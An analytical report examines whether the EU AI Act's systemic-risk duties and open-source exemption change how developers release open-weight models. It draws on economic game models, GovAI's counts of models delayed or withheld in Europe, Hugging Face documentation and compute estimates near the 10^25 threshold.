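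The most useful result for judging the Act is that, without regulation, the developer generally moves towards a fully closed release as its model's starting performance rises, even when reputation is worth a good deal. Qiu and colleagues found this by setting p to zero and varying starting performance, the value of reputation and the way the firms bargain. A strong model earns enough from subscriptions and licences without anyone else's improvements. A developer with a weak model may open it partly or fully, either because the specialist's work makes the model worth buying or because reputation is worth more than the small revenue the developer gives up.

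This pattern remains even without the game's assumption that strong models are expensive to open. With the numbers from the worked example but no release cost, a developer whose model has starting performance 0.1 earns 0.09 if the model is half-open and 0.05 if it is closed, so the developer still opens it. At starting performance 1, the developer earns 0.38 if the model is half-open and 0.49 if it is closed, so the model stays closed.

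A company might publish its small models and keep its best one closed, as Meta now does, even without the AI Act, so this pattern alone cannot prove that the law has an effect. Evidence of deterrence would have to show a change in the pattern that commercial motives don't explain.

Qiu and colleagues compare the prediction with real models and find that models with higher user ratings tend to have more closed components. They also plot scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and find closed models ahead by several months. But the plot is rough, and it labels Google's Gemma 2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models as closed although their weights were public. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 had scored 87.2 per cent, nearly matching the 87.3 per cent of the best closed model in the data. Every model in the comparison also came out before August 2025, when the Act's duties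 began to apply.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found a similar pattern in a regression using data on major language models and their benchmark scores. Developers whose model led the best existing open model by 10 points, on a 100-point scale, were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. For-profit developers were less likely than others to release openly, but large technology companies were about 20 per cent more likely to than other for-profit firms.

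Habibi's theory explains the choice between open and closed release by commercial incentives and does not include any law. Publishing a model speeds up its improvement, because outsiders contribute, while keeping it closed brings in licence fees now. A small firm has few products of its own to improve, so it prefers the fees. A firm that owned nearly every possible application would have little need for outside contributions. Firms in between, with many products but only a modest share of all possible applications, gain the most from openness. When a firm has a large lead over open rivals, the fees outweigh the benefits of openness. The firm may then even want to slow open-source development, so the same commercial position could explain both why it keeps its model closed and why it calls for regulation of open ones.

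Developers also seem to publish their models mostly for long-term benefits. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated a game with several competing developers, using data from Hugging Face and model documentation. The short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. They argue that developers accept the shortfall because they learn from the people who build on their models, which improves the next generation and attracts more users. They infer this long-term value from what would make the developers' actual choices profitable, without observing it directly, so it could also include motives that their game leaves out, such as a legal exemption. But if they are roughly right, saving the cost of some documentation matters little in a decision about who will be using the developer's models in several years.

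### Lock-in and competition

Developers can also change how open their models are for commercial reasons, even when the models' quality stays the same. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an established developer that expects a competitor the following year. The developer sets a fee and a level of openness, and a customer builds an application on its model. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, which increases use and revenue. It also makes the competitor's model cheaper to adapt later, since the customer can reuse public tools and configurations. The developer benefits from the customer's experience, because the more the customer uses its model, the better the customer's staff know how to adapt that model in particular.

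The customer stays if this experience is worth at least as much as the help the competitor gets from openness, that is, if kQ₁ ≥ η₁. Here k is the strength of learning, Q₁ is how much the customer invests in adapting the model in the first period, and η₁ is openness in that period.

The developer's strategy depends on how strong learning is. If learning is weak, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave ("Harvest"). If learning is stronger, it still charges a high fee but restricts openness to keep the customer ("Defend"). If learning is very strong, it cuts the fee and makes the model more open again, though not fully, because heavy use will keep the customer from leaving ("Dominate").

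The move from Harvest to Defend can be abrupt. At one set of values that Xu and colleagues use for their charts, the developer cuts openness from 1.5 (fully open) to about 0.3 when k passes about 0.19. This happens in a game with no regulation, but an observer who saw it in the year a law took effect could easily blame the law.

Xu and colleagues also test a law that requires full openness. Under this law, a developer that had charged a low fee to keep its customer can no longer keep that customer, so it raises the fee. With k at 0.26 and other values unchanged, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the customer's first-period investment in adaptation falls from about 5.4 to 3.1 despite the greater openness. Total benefit to firms and users also falls. They call this an openness trap, and it occurs only when learning is strong and doesn't carry over well to a competitor's model. The trap isn't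 a prediction about the AI Act, which doesn't require anyone to open a model, but it is a reason to examine prices as well as licences when a developer responds to a rule about openness.

*Navigating the Deployment Dilemma and Innovation Paradox* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) models competition between a closed developer and an open-source community, taking the community's openness as given. A third firm either pays for the closed model or runs the open one on its own hardware. If the community's models trail the closed developer's by a fixed distance, the third firm always pays for the closed model. If the community builds strong models independently, the third firm may choose the open one. Depending on conditions, that competition either encourages or discourages innovation by the closed developer. The results bear on what Europe might lose or gain if a law reduced open releases, but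 they can't show whether a law would reduce them, because no player in the game decides whether to publish a model.

### Duties that apply whatever the licence

None of these games includes duties like those in the AI Act's top tier, which apply to both open and closed models. But the payoffs in Qiu and colleagues' game are easy to adapt to include such duties. The illustration below does this with invented numbers and is not a published result.

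If a developer bears a cost p whether its model is open or closed, p lowers both payoffs equally and doesn't affect the choice between open and closed release. But if p makes both payoffs negative, the developer withdraws. A cost that falls only on open models, such as extra safety work before release, lowers only the payoff from openness and so favours closed release.

Suppose a developer would earn 0.49 from a closed model and, because it values reputation highly, 0.55 from an open one.

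| Duties | Closed payoff | Open payoff | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.55 | Open |
| 0.30 on closed models only | 0.19 | 0.55 | Open |
| 0.30 on both | 0.19 | 0.25 | Open |
| 0.60 on both | −0.11 | −0.05 | Withdraw |
| 0.30 on both, and 0.10 more on open models | 0.19 | 0.15 | Closed |

This developer changes its decision if open models alone carry an extra cost of 0.10, but not if open and closed models both carry an extra cost of 0.30.

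A law can make open releases drop at the compute threshold without deterring any of them. Suppose a developer with slightly different payoffs would earn 0.49 from a closed model and 0.40 from an open one, so that with no law it would stay closed. Below the threshold, a duty of 0.30 on closed models only would persuade it to open, since it would earn 0.40 instead of 0.19. Above the threshold, the same duty falls on both, and it would stay closed, earning 0.19 instead of 0.10. The law would have encouraged openness below the threshold and left the choice above it unchanged, but the drop would look as though the heavier duties had deterred open releases. Comparing models on either side of the threshold can't separate these two explanations without some evidence of what developers did before the law or outside its reach.

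The game has only one market, so a developer that withdraws earns nothing, but a real developer can leave Europe and keep selling elsewhere. If Europe supplied a fifth of the 0.49 that a closed model earns, the developer would do better to leave than accept any European duty costing more than about 0.10, even though it could easily afford to pay. A developer of open weights may give up less by leaving, because it earns little directly from European users and builds its reputation wherever people download the files. This fits the expectation that developers would exclude Europe before they stopped publishing weights.

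### Harm, liability and timing

The systemic-risk duties exist because a model might do serious harm, and the games about openness mostly leave harm out. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes it. A private laboratory in this model weighs its profit against the part of the harm that it has to bear:

U(laboratory) = π − χJ

Here π is profit, J is the expected harm over time, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. A liability law would raise χ. Under this formula, the laboratory publishes its weights if the extra profit exceeds χ times the extra harm. Stricter liability discourages open release if openness adds to harm, and encourages it if openness reduces harm, for instance by helping defenders more than attackers.

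Commey's own results leave it uncertain which of these holds. Commey ranks release policies by their value to society, assuming at baseline that sophisticated attackers would find a substitute for a withheld model in about 1.05 years on average, and defenders in about 1.43. With these and the other baseline figures, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and then publish it with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of cases and permanent control in 18.3 per cent. Widening the range of assumptions raised the share for permanent control to 32.3 per cent, and narrowing it lowered the share to 7.7 per cent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, so they give a legislator little basis for predicting whether liability would encourage or discourage open release.

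A laboratory can also choose to stagger a release without being required to. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a laboratory decides when defenders and attackers get access to its model. Giving both access at once leaves defenders no safer, because their protection comes from being ahead, so the laboratory does best to give defenders early access. This result held across a range of capability estimates supplied by a panel of language models. A gap between limited and general release is therefore weak evidence that a law caused the delay.

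The effect of a safety rule also depends on which firm it binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and specialists in three fields. A weak safety requirement on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the fields, because the developer could invest less and leave the specialists to reach the minimum. A requirement on the developer alone raised safety slightly in all three. This supports placing some duties on the model's developer, as the AI Act does, but the developer in the game can't respond by closing its model or leaving the market.

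No published game combines these pieces. The games by Qiu, Xu and Wu and their colleagues leave out safety harm, and each has at most one competing source of models. Adding more rivals would probably change the answer. If several companies already give away comparable models, a closed model earns less, so its developer might open it for a smaller legal saving. None of the games includes jurisdictions with different laws.

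They also leave out a developer's standing with regulators. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that firms may aim for an official threshold even when the penalty for missing it is tiny, or because they expect competitors to meet it. The exemption would then influence firms more than its cash value suggests. A developer might also withhold a model from Europe to put pressure on lawmakers who are still revising the rules. In the game, the developer can't gain from such pressure because the regulator announces the rule once and never changes it.

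## Counts of models delayed or withheld in Europe

The best available count of models delayed or withheld in Europe is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI found that European regulation had delayed or blocked some of them, but the main barrier was data protection law, and there was no strong evidence that the AI Act had played a part. The finding about the Act is limited because its duties applied for only the last ten months of the period, and a comparison between places can't detect a developer that has stopped publishing weights everywhere.

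### What GovAI counted

A case is a release that reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or not at all. For each case, the researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason. They call these judgements tentative, and the primary reason they give may not be the only one.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Number of releases this implies, allowing for rounding | 40 to 43 | 25 to 28 |
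| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |

GovAI reports 68 delays and non-releases in total, almost certainly counting a release twice if it was delayed or withheld in both the EU and the UK. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 and 7 per cent is about 26, which add up to 68 allowing for rounding. If 68 were the number of different releases affected, at most three could have been delayed or withheld in both places. That is hard to believe, since Meta had high rates in both and the two places have similar data protection laws. The number of different releases affected is therefore between 40 and 68.

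Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, which raised the overall average. If Meta made 80 of the 375 releases, for example, it would account for about 21 of the EU cases, and the rate for the other three companies would be about 7 per cent.

Most of the affected models were not the best available at the time. GovAI checked which model led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and found that the UK never had to wait for the leading model. The EU waited once, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. European developers could use the model through its API the same day as Americans, but the web app arrived 71 days later.

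The Claude case also shows that "released in Europe" can mean several things for one model, and open weights add another meaning. GovAI's totals combine downloadable models with models available only through an app or API, so they don't show how many of the roughly 41 EU cases involve open weights. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models. Most of the open-weight cases are probably Meta's, since Meta released its main model line with open weights for several years and excluded the EU in some of its licences.

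Such a licence is hard to classify. Someone in Berlin may be able to download the file on the day of release but have no right to use it, so whether the release counts as on time or withheld depends on whether one measures access or rights. The result can also depend on whether one counts apps or weights. After the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but the weights remained freely downloadable, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out.

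Release dates can also differ between channels. Commey notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. He recommends recording separate dates for the announcement, hosted access, weights and actual deployment. A researcher who records only one date per model could miss that a developer launched its chatbot everywhere at once but held back the weights.

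### Which laws caused the delays

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other factors, such as too little computing capacity, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three are in neither group. The 56 include UK cases, but even if regulation was the main cause of every UK case, at least 28 of the 56 must be EU cases. Regulation was therefore the main reason that the EU received about 7 to 11 per cent of all releases late or not at all.

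The main regulatory barrier was data protection, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more obstacles than text models. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, who names the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as the primary cause.

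The GDPR applies to companies that handle personal data, whether or not they develop AI, and has no equivalent of the AI Act's open-source exemption. The delays it caused are therefore not evidence for the exemption effect or the deterrent effect. They do support one step in the deterrence argument, because they show that large developers will leave Europe out of a release when they see a legal risk there. If the systemic-risk duties came to seem as risky as the GDPR once did, some developers might respond the same way.

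Attributing causes from public sources means relying heavily on what companies say. A company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for a delay, and a company with an unfinished product may use regulation as an excuse. Other companies may keep quiet about legal worries to avoid a regulator's attention. Even so, regulation would still account for at least half of the total unless GovAI were wrong about at least 23 of the 56 cases it attributed to regulation.

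Deciding which regulation was responsible is harder. In 2024, Meta launched its AI assistant in the UK and several other countries but not in the EU. Engadget's *Meta AI will launch in six more countries today, including the UK* reported that Meta had earlier cited concerns over EU regulation when it withheld its multimodal services there. PhoneArena's *UK Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users now get Meta AI* gave a more specific reason, that EU regulators objected to Meta training models on Facebook and Instagram users' data. The first explanation alone doesn't show whether the concern was the GDPR, the AI Act, which had just become law, or the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms. Markeviciute lists all three among the reasons companies most often give for late launches in Europe.

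The AI Act could therefore have influenced some of the cases that GovAI attributes to data protection. Its influence is unlikely to have been large, since most of the period came before the Act's duties applied. The finding of "no strong evidence" that the Act caused delays is still weaker than the headline of Figueiredo (2026), *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. The article also reports the researchers' warning that enforcement of the Act could create barriers later.

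### Ten months of duties

The Act's duties overlap with only ten of the study's 96 months, and the Commission's enforcement powers with none.

GovAI found no public release between January and May 2026 that any of the four companies delayed in the EU or withheld from it. This is the most informative result from the ten months because it rules out delays that the Act caused but GovAI attributed to something else. At least for these companies and these five months, the Act's duties did not make Europeans wait longer than Americans for a public model.

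The absence of delays is unlikely to be due to chance. If the companies made 40 public releases in those months and each had the long-run 11 per cent chance of a delay in the EU, the probability of no delays would be about 1 per cent. This calculation treats each release as a separate decision, but a company may decide on a whole family of models at once, which would make the probability higher. But delays had already become less common over the preceding years. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had grown from research organisations into commercial ones, with established compliance teams and more to gain from selling widely, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

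A change in which companies were releasing models may also have contributed to the fall. Muse Spark, released in spring 2026, was Meta's first AI model in a year, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. So for much of the time the duties applied, the company most likely to withhold models from Europe had no new models. If Meta made 80 of the 375 releases, as in the example above, removing those releases would lower the EU rate from 11 to about 7 per cent without any company changing its behaviour. That would explain part of the fall, but not a rate of zero.

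The Act also put less pressure on these releases than one might assume from the dates. Some may have fallen under the grace period that runs until August 2027, and developers whose duties did apply faced no fine for neglecting them. A company that would leave Europe only to avoid penalties therefore had little reason to leave yet.

### What the UK comparison can identify

The UK kept its version of the GDPR when it left the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act. The difference between the two, 11 per cent against 7, may therefore reflect the Act's effect, but it does not establish it.

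The dates rule out the AI Act's duties on models as the cause of most of the gap. In early 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, in the UK before the EU, as MSPoweruser reported in *ChatGPT's Operator, its new AI agent, is yet to launch in Europe*. Meta's assistant had also reached the UK before the EU in 2024. Both gaps opened before any of these duties applied. A developer might have acted in anticipation, but it would have had little reason to hold back an existing product months before the law took effect.

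GovAI's explanation is that the EU enforced data protection more aggressively than the UK and was slower to clarify how the rules apply to training and using language models. Companies can face different legal risks under nearly identical statutes. The UK comparison therefore holds the wording of privacy law roughly constant, but not how regulators apply it. It also doesn't control for the Digital Markets Act, which applies in the EU but not in the UK.

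The change in the gap over time would be better evidence of the AI Act's effect than the gap's size. Regulators' habits and the Digital Markets Act were already contributing to the gap before August 2025, so if nothing but the AI Act changed after that date, a wider gap would suggest that the Act had widened it. The method's weakness is its assumption that nothing else changed. Suppose clearer privacy guidance cut the gap by three percentage points while the AI Act added one. The gap would narrow by two points, and the Act would appear harmless although it had kept some models out.

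Neither the EU nor the UK had any delays in early 2026, so the problem doesn't arise for that period, but it may return in later data. Markeviciute reports that the European Parliament is considering changes that would make the EU's data rules more workable for AI developers, and that the EU's review of its copyright rules could create a new obstacle. Either could alter the gap between the EU and the UK while the Commission starts to enforce the AI Act.

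The comparison also fails if developers treat the UK and the EU as one region. Some of Tencent's licences exclude both. If the AI Act were the reason, there would be no gap between them, even though the Act had reduced access in the UK and all 27 EU countries.

### Weights that nobody publishes

GovAI's method can detect a delay only when a model is available in one place and not in another. If a developer keeps a model's weights private worldwide, the method records no delay, even though that decision matters most to the claim that legal duties discourage open release.

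| What a developer might do in response to the law | What a comparison with the US would show |
|---|---|
| Publish weights in the US but not in the EU | A non-release |
| Publish weights in the EU some months later | A delay |
| Publish weights worldwide under a licence that excludes the EU | A non-release or nothing, depending on whether the count goes by rights or access |
| Keep the weights closed everywhere and sell access everywhere | Nothing |
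| Postpone the release everywhere to finish safety tests | Nothing |
| Release everywhere early, to beat the August 2025 deadline | Nothing |
| Publish weights it would otherwise have kept closed | An ordinary release, on time |

The last row is the exemption effect. A model released with open weights only because of the exemption looks like any other open-weight model, so the count is no better a measure of how much the law encourages open release than of how much it discourages it.

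A count of regional delays can miss a developer's move from open to closed models, as Meta's recent releases show. Meta was known for open models, but it released Muse Spark as a closed one during the period that GovAI studied. In October 2026, it published the weights of a coding model, Muse Spark Open, but kept its more capable Muse Wonder closed, as Constantin reported in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026). If Meta sells access to a closed model in Europe and America from the same day, its record in such a count improves, even though Europeans who used to download its best models no longer can. The move may well have nothing to do with Europe. Meta cited safety and capabilities, and the economic games predict that developers will keep strong models closed even without any law.

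GovAI's sample is also limited to four American developers, of which only Meta relied mainly on open weights. It leaves out DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as well as the French developer Mistral, all of which have different incentives. CEPS argues that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models are largely beyond the reach of European enforcement, which would weaken any deterrent. A European developer can't easily abandon its home market, so if the duties deterred it, it would be more likely to keep its weights closed than to exclude the EU. The 11 per cent rate among four American companies is therefore a poor guide to how often Europe misses out on open-weight models.

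### Since August 2026

No count yet covers the period since the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Future counts will have to separate delays caused by the AI Act from those caused by American security policy, which is a newer factor. In early 2026, companies gave several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations, and GovAI left these out of its finding on public releases. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the US government issued a directive in June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable and Mythos, and suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

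The American restrictions have also changed quickly. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a reversal of policy on Mythos and reports that, after government pressure, OpenAI would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model months late (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). A simple count of delayed models in 2026 would include such cases and could make the AI Act look responsible for them.

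Enforcement may also take time to affect releases. The Commission's AI Office has said its private compliance talks with developers will continue after 2 August 2026 and may intensify, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The office may use its formal powers if the talks don't resolve its concerns. A count for late 2026 might therefore show little effect even if fines would later change developers' decisions.

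For now there are only individual cases, such as Meta's Muse, a personal agent that runs on a closed model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported in September that Muse would be available only in the US at first. It reached the UK in November and the EU in early December, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). The EU waited about three months, and the UK, which has no AI Act, waited for most of that time too. EU law could explain at most the five weeks or so between the UK and EU launches, which an ordinary staggered rollout could also explain.

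## Whether developers claim the exemption or stay under the threshold

Release counts don't show which models developers opened only because of the exemption. A developer may reveal its reasons by citing the exemption in the model's documentation, choosing a licence that meets the Act's conditions, or keeping the training run below 10^25 operations. All three also have ordinary commercial explanations, so they are not enough to show that the law caused the developer's choices.

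### Mentions of the Act on Hugging Face

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the public contents of Hugging Face up to early September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model developers. The search covered more than 4.2 million repository cards (the documentation on a model's or dataset's front page), over a million discussions and the messages attached to about 73 million file changes.

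The researchers searched for "AI Act", "AIA", "Artificial Intelligence Act" and the regulation's number. Two of them separately labelled the 3,332 matches and agreed on 96 per cent. More than half of the matches were irrelevant, many because "aia" is the standard code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. That left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 file changes.

Of about two million model cards, 1,012 (roughly one in 2,000) mentioned the Act. Nearly all of these (955) contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Typically, the model's owner said that it complied, or assigned responsibility to users or to the developer of an underlying model.

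Only nine cards on the site claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. None of those that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote relies on the open-source exemption. One owner argued that the model had used too little compute to count as general-purpose, and another argued that no authority existed to certify the model. The researchers had no separate label for the exemption, so some of the compliance statements may mention it, but the researchers would probably have reported this if many did.

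In one discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two open-weight image models, said they had retired them partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements in 2026. This is weak evidence of a deterrent effect, because the models dated from 2022 and the owners were also consolidating their range. Epoch AI estimates that even the later Stable Diffusion 3 took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, so the duties on general-purpose models probably didn't apply to its predecessors. The Act's separate rules on marking AI-generated images may have influenced the decision more.

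### Why silence is weak evidence

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that some publishers may say nothing about compliance because they are relying on the exemption. This is possible because developers don't have to file anything to use it. The researchers add that many publishers would be wrong to rely on it, because uploading a model to Hugging Face doesn't make it open source under the Act. They cite an earlier study in which only 37.8 per cent of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence.

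But most owners probably say nothing about the exemption because they have no duties to be exempt from. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models, open and closed, had probably passed 10^23 operations by May 2025. Hugging Face hosts about three million model repositories. Even if the number of large models had grown tenfold by September 2026 and all of them were on the site, they would make up about one repository in a thousand. Most of the rest are small models or modified copies of other people's.

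Developers that do have duties often document them outside Hugging Face. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for the training-data summaries that the Act requires. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), it reported finding OpenAI's summary on a general help page about the Act and coming across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's almost by accident. The Hugging Face search also left out text in other languages and repositories that require users to accept terms before downloading.

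The summaries are a better guide to developers' behaviour than mentions of the Act, because open developers have to publish them too. By 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models lacked one. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others had recently released models. The Lab's total has since risen to 80, according to its page on *GPAI Training Transparency*.

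Being exempt from some duties doesn't benefit a developer that ignores the rest. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open weights, and if the Lab is right about them, the exemption is very unlikely to be why they publish. The Lab could be wrong, because the summaries are hard to find and outsiders can't always tell which models have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer may also do the work that the exemption waives. The Swiss developers of Apertus release their weights under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes two documents that they publish for the EU, a training-data summary and a Code of Practice document on transparency and copyright. The exemption would spare them most of the transparency work if their licence terms qualify, but they seem to have wanted to do it anyway.

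### Licences and the open-source label

Researchers who audit openness usually apply a stricter standard than the Act. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) assessed more than 45 text and image systems on 14 dimensions, including training data, documentation, licensing and access. They found that many systems described as open source were "open weight" at best, and accused many providers of withholding information about data to avoid scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny.

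The European Open Source AI Index does similar work on newer models. The April 2026 version of its *Hunyuan* entry covers a small model that Tencent released in July 2025. The weights, training code, architecture and model card are public, but the Index found no datasheet or research paper, and the licence is Tencent's own. The custom licence could decide whether the model qualifies for the exemption, but the missing datasheet wouldn't matter. A poor score in an openness audit therefore doesn't mean that a model fails the Act's test.

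Counting licence labels doesn't show how many models qualify for the exemption either. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of models and datasets, warns that a permissive label may not confer the rights it suggests, because the legal terms are in the licence files and notices. An accurate count requires reading those.

Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) states in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that 97 per cent of Chinese open models use permissive licences, 12 per cent disclose basic training data and 88 per cent are accessible in the EU. The article names no source for these figures, and no published study appears to contain them. It also treats the 12 per cent as a failure to meet the Act's definition of open source, but that definition doesn't require developers to disclose their data. Even if the 97 per cent is accurate, it doesn't show why developers chose those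 licences.

### Did the Act lead Meta to call Llama open source?

In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about companies that call restricted models open source. Their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), hosted by the Open Source Initiative, gives Meta's Llama models as an example because anyone who built a highly successful product on them had to negotiate a special licence with Meta. The members asked the Commission to make clear that such models do not count as open source under the Act, and the guidelines did so three months later.

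The letter shows that legislators feared companies would use the open-source label to get lighter duties. In *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, looked into whether Meta had this motive. He asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find every mention of open source in the Act, then checked two of the recitals himself. The Act has special rules for open source but doesn't adopt the Open Source Initiative's definition. Willison, who stressed that he was not a lawyer, found it credible that lighter duties were part of Meta's reason for calling Llama open source.

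He later added an objection from Steve O'Grady, who pointed out that Meta had been misusing the term for much longer. In 2017, for instance, Meta had a custom licence for React, its library for building web pages.

Meta also had little to gain from the exemption. Its largest Llama 3.1 model was far above the compute threshold, where the exemption is unavailable. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* noted that the Llama 4 licence, which came out in the same month as Willison's post, denied people and companies based in the EU rights to its multimodal models. This suggests that Meta did not write the licence to qualify for the EU exemption. Meta may still have called its models open source to influence how the Commission would define the term, but that would not explain its decision to publish weights, which it was already doing.

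### Commercial reasons for permissive licences

Some developers chose permissive licences before the exemption existed. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) lists Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Mistral 7B, from France, both under Apache 2.0. They came out in May and September 2023, months before negotiators agreed on the Act.

Permissive terms also attract users. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appealed to people because they were free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted on Willison's blog, called the licences of Llama and Google's Gemma very restrictive compared with those of their Chinese rivals. A company competing with DeepSeek for users would have reason to loosen its licence regardless of European law.

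Openness can also make up for a lack of money or hardware. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, can spread its influence through open weights even when it can't serve every user itself. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argues that an open model gets attention more easily than a closed one that nobody wants to pay for.

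Moonshot added a commercial condition to the licence for Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to ZURB's *Kimi K3 Broke the Rule That Open Meant Cheap*, the licence mostly resembles the permissive MIT licence, but large hosting companies with revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement. On the Commission's reading, that condition alone would disqualify the model from the exemption. Moonshot apparently cared more about income from hosts than about the exemption. If the exemption strongly influenced licensing, developers should have become more reluctant to add such conditions after August 2025, so Moonshot's choice is evidence against a strong influence.

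K3 may have had no exemption to lose, however. It uses about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so training it on more than about 33 trillion tokens would have put it above the compute threshold.

The Act doesn't seem to have determined when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, although this release looks more like a response to the law. OpenAI published the weights under Apache 2.0 on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties took effect. Releasing the model on 1 August would have given OpenAI until August 2027 to comply. The exemption would also save it little work, because it already has to prepare documentation for its closed models.

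### Open models and the compute threshold

Epoch AI estimates training compute for hundreds of models. The table combines figures from Epoch's 2025 list of models above 10^25 operations and its comparison of open and closed models, which runs to May 2026.

| Model | Release of weights or service | Access | Estimated operations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | June 2024 | Open | 1.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
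| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Open | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely |
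| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | Closed | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative |

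At first sight, this supports the view that the threshold discourages developers from releasing open models above it. Three companies published the weights of models above the threshold in mid-2024, before any duties applied. The newer open models in the table are all below it, while the closed ones are all above it.

But the newer open models are well below the threshold, having used between 40 and 58 per cent of the permitted compute. A developer that wanted the largest model it could train outside the top tier could have used about 7 × 10^24 operations and stayed below the threshold even if its estimate was 30 per cent too low. Alibaba came closer to the threshold in September 2024 with the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 operations, then used less compute for its 2025 model.

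The true totals may be closer to the threshold than the estimates are. *Limite 1B* (2026) stresses that the parameter-and-token formula estimates compute rather than measuring it. Published figures for different models also include different stages of training, and they often leave out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to improve reasoning. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. Even so, Kimi K2.5 would need another 4.2 × 10^24 operations, nearly three-quarters of its estimated total, to reach the threshold.

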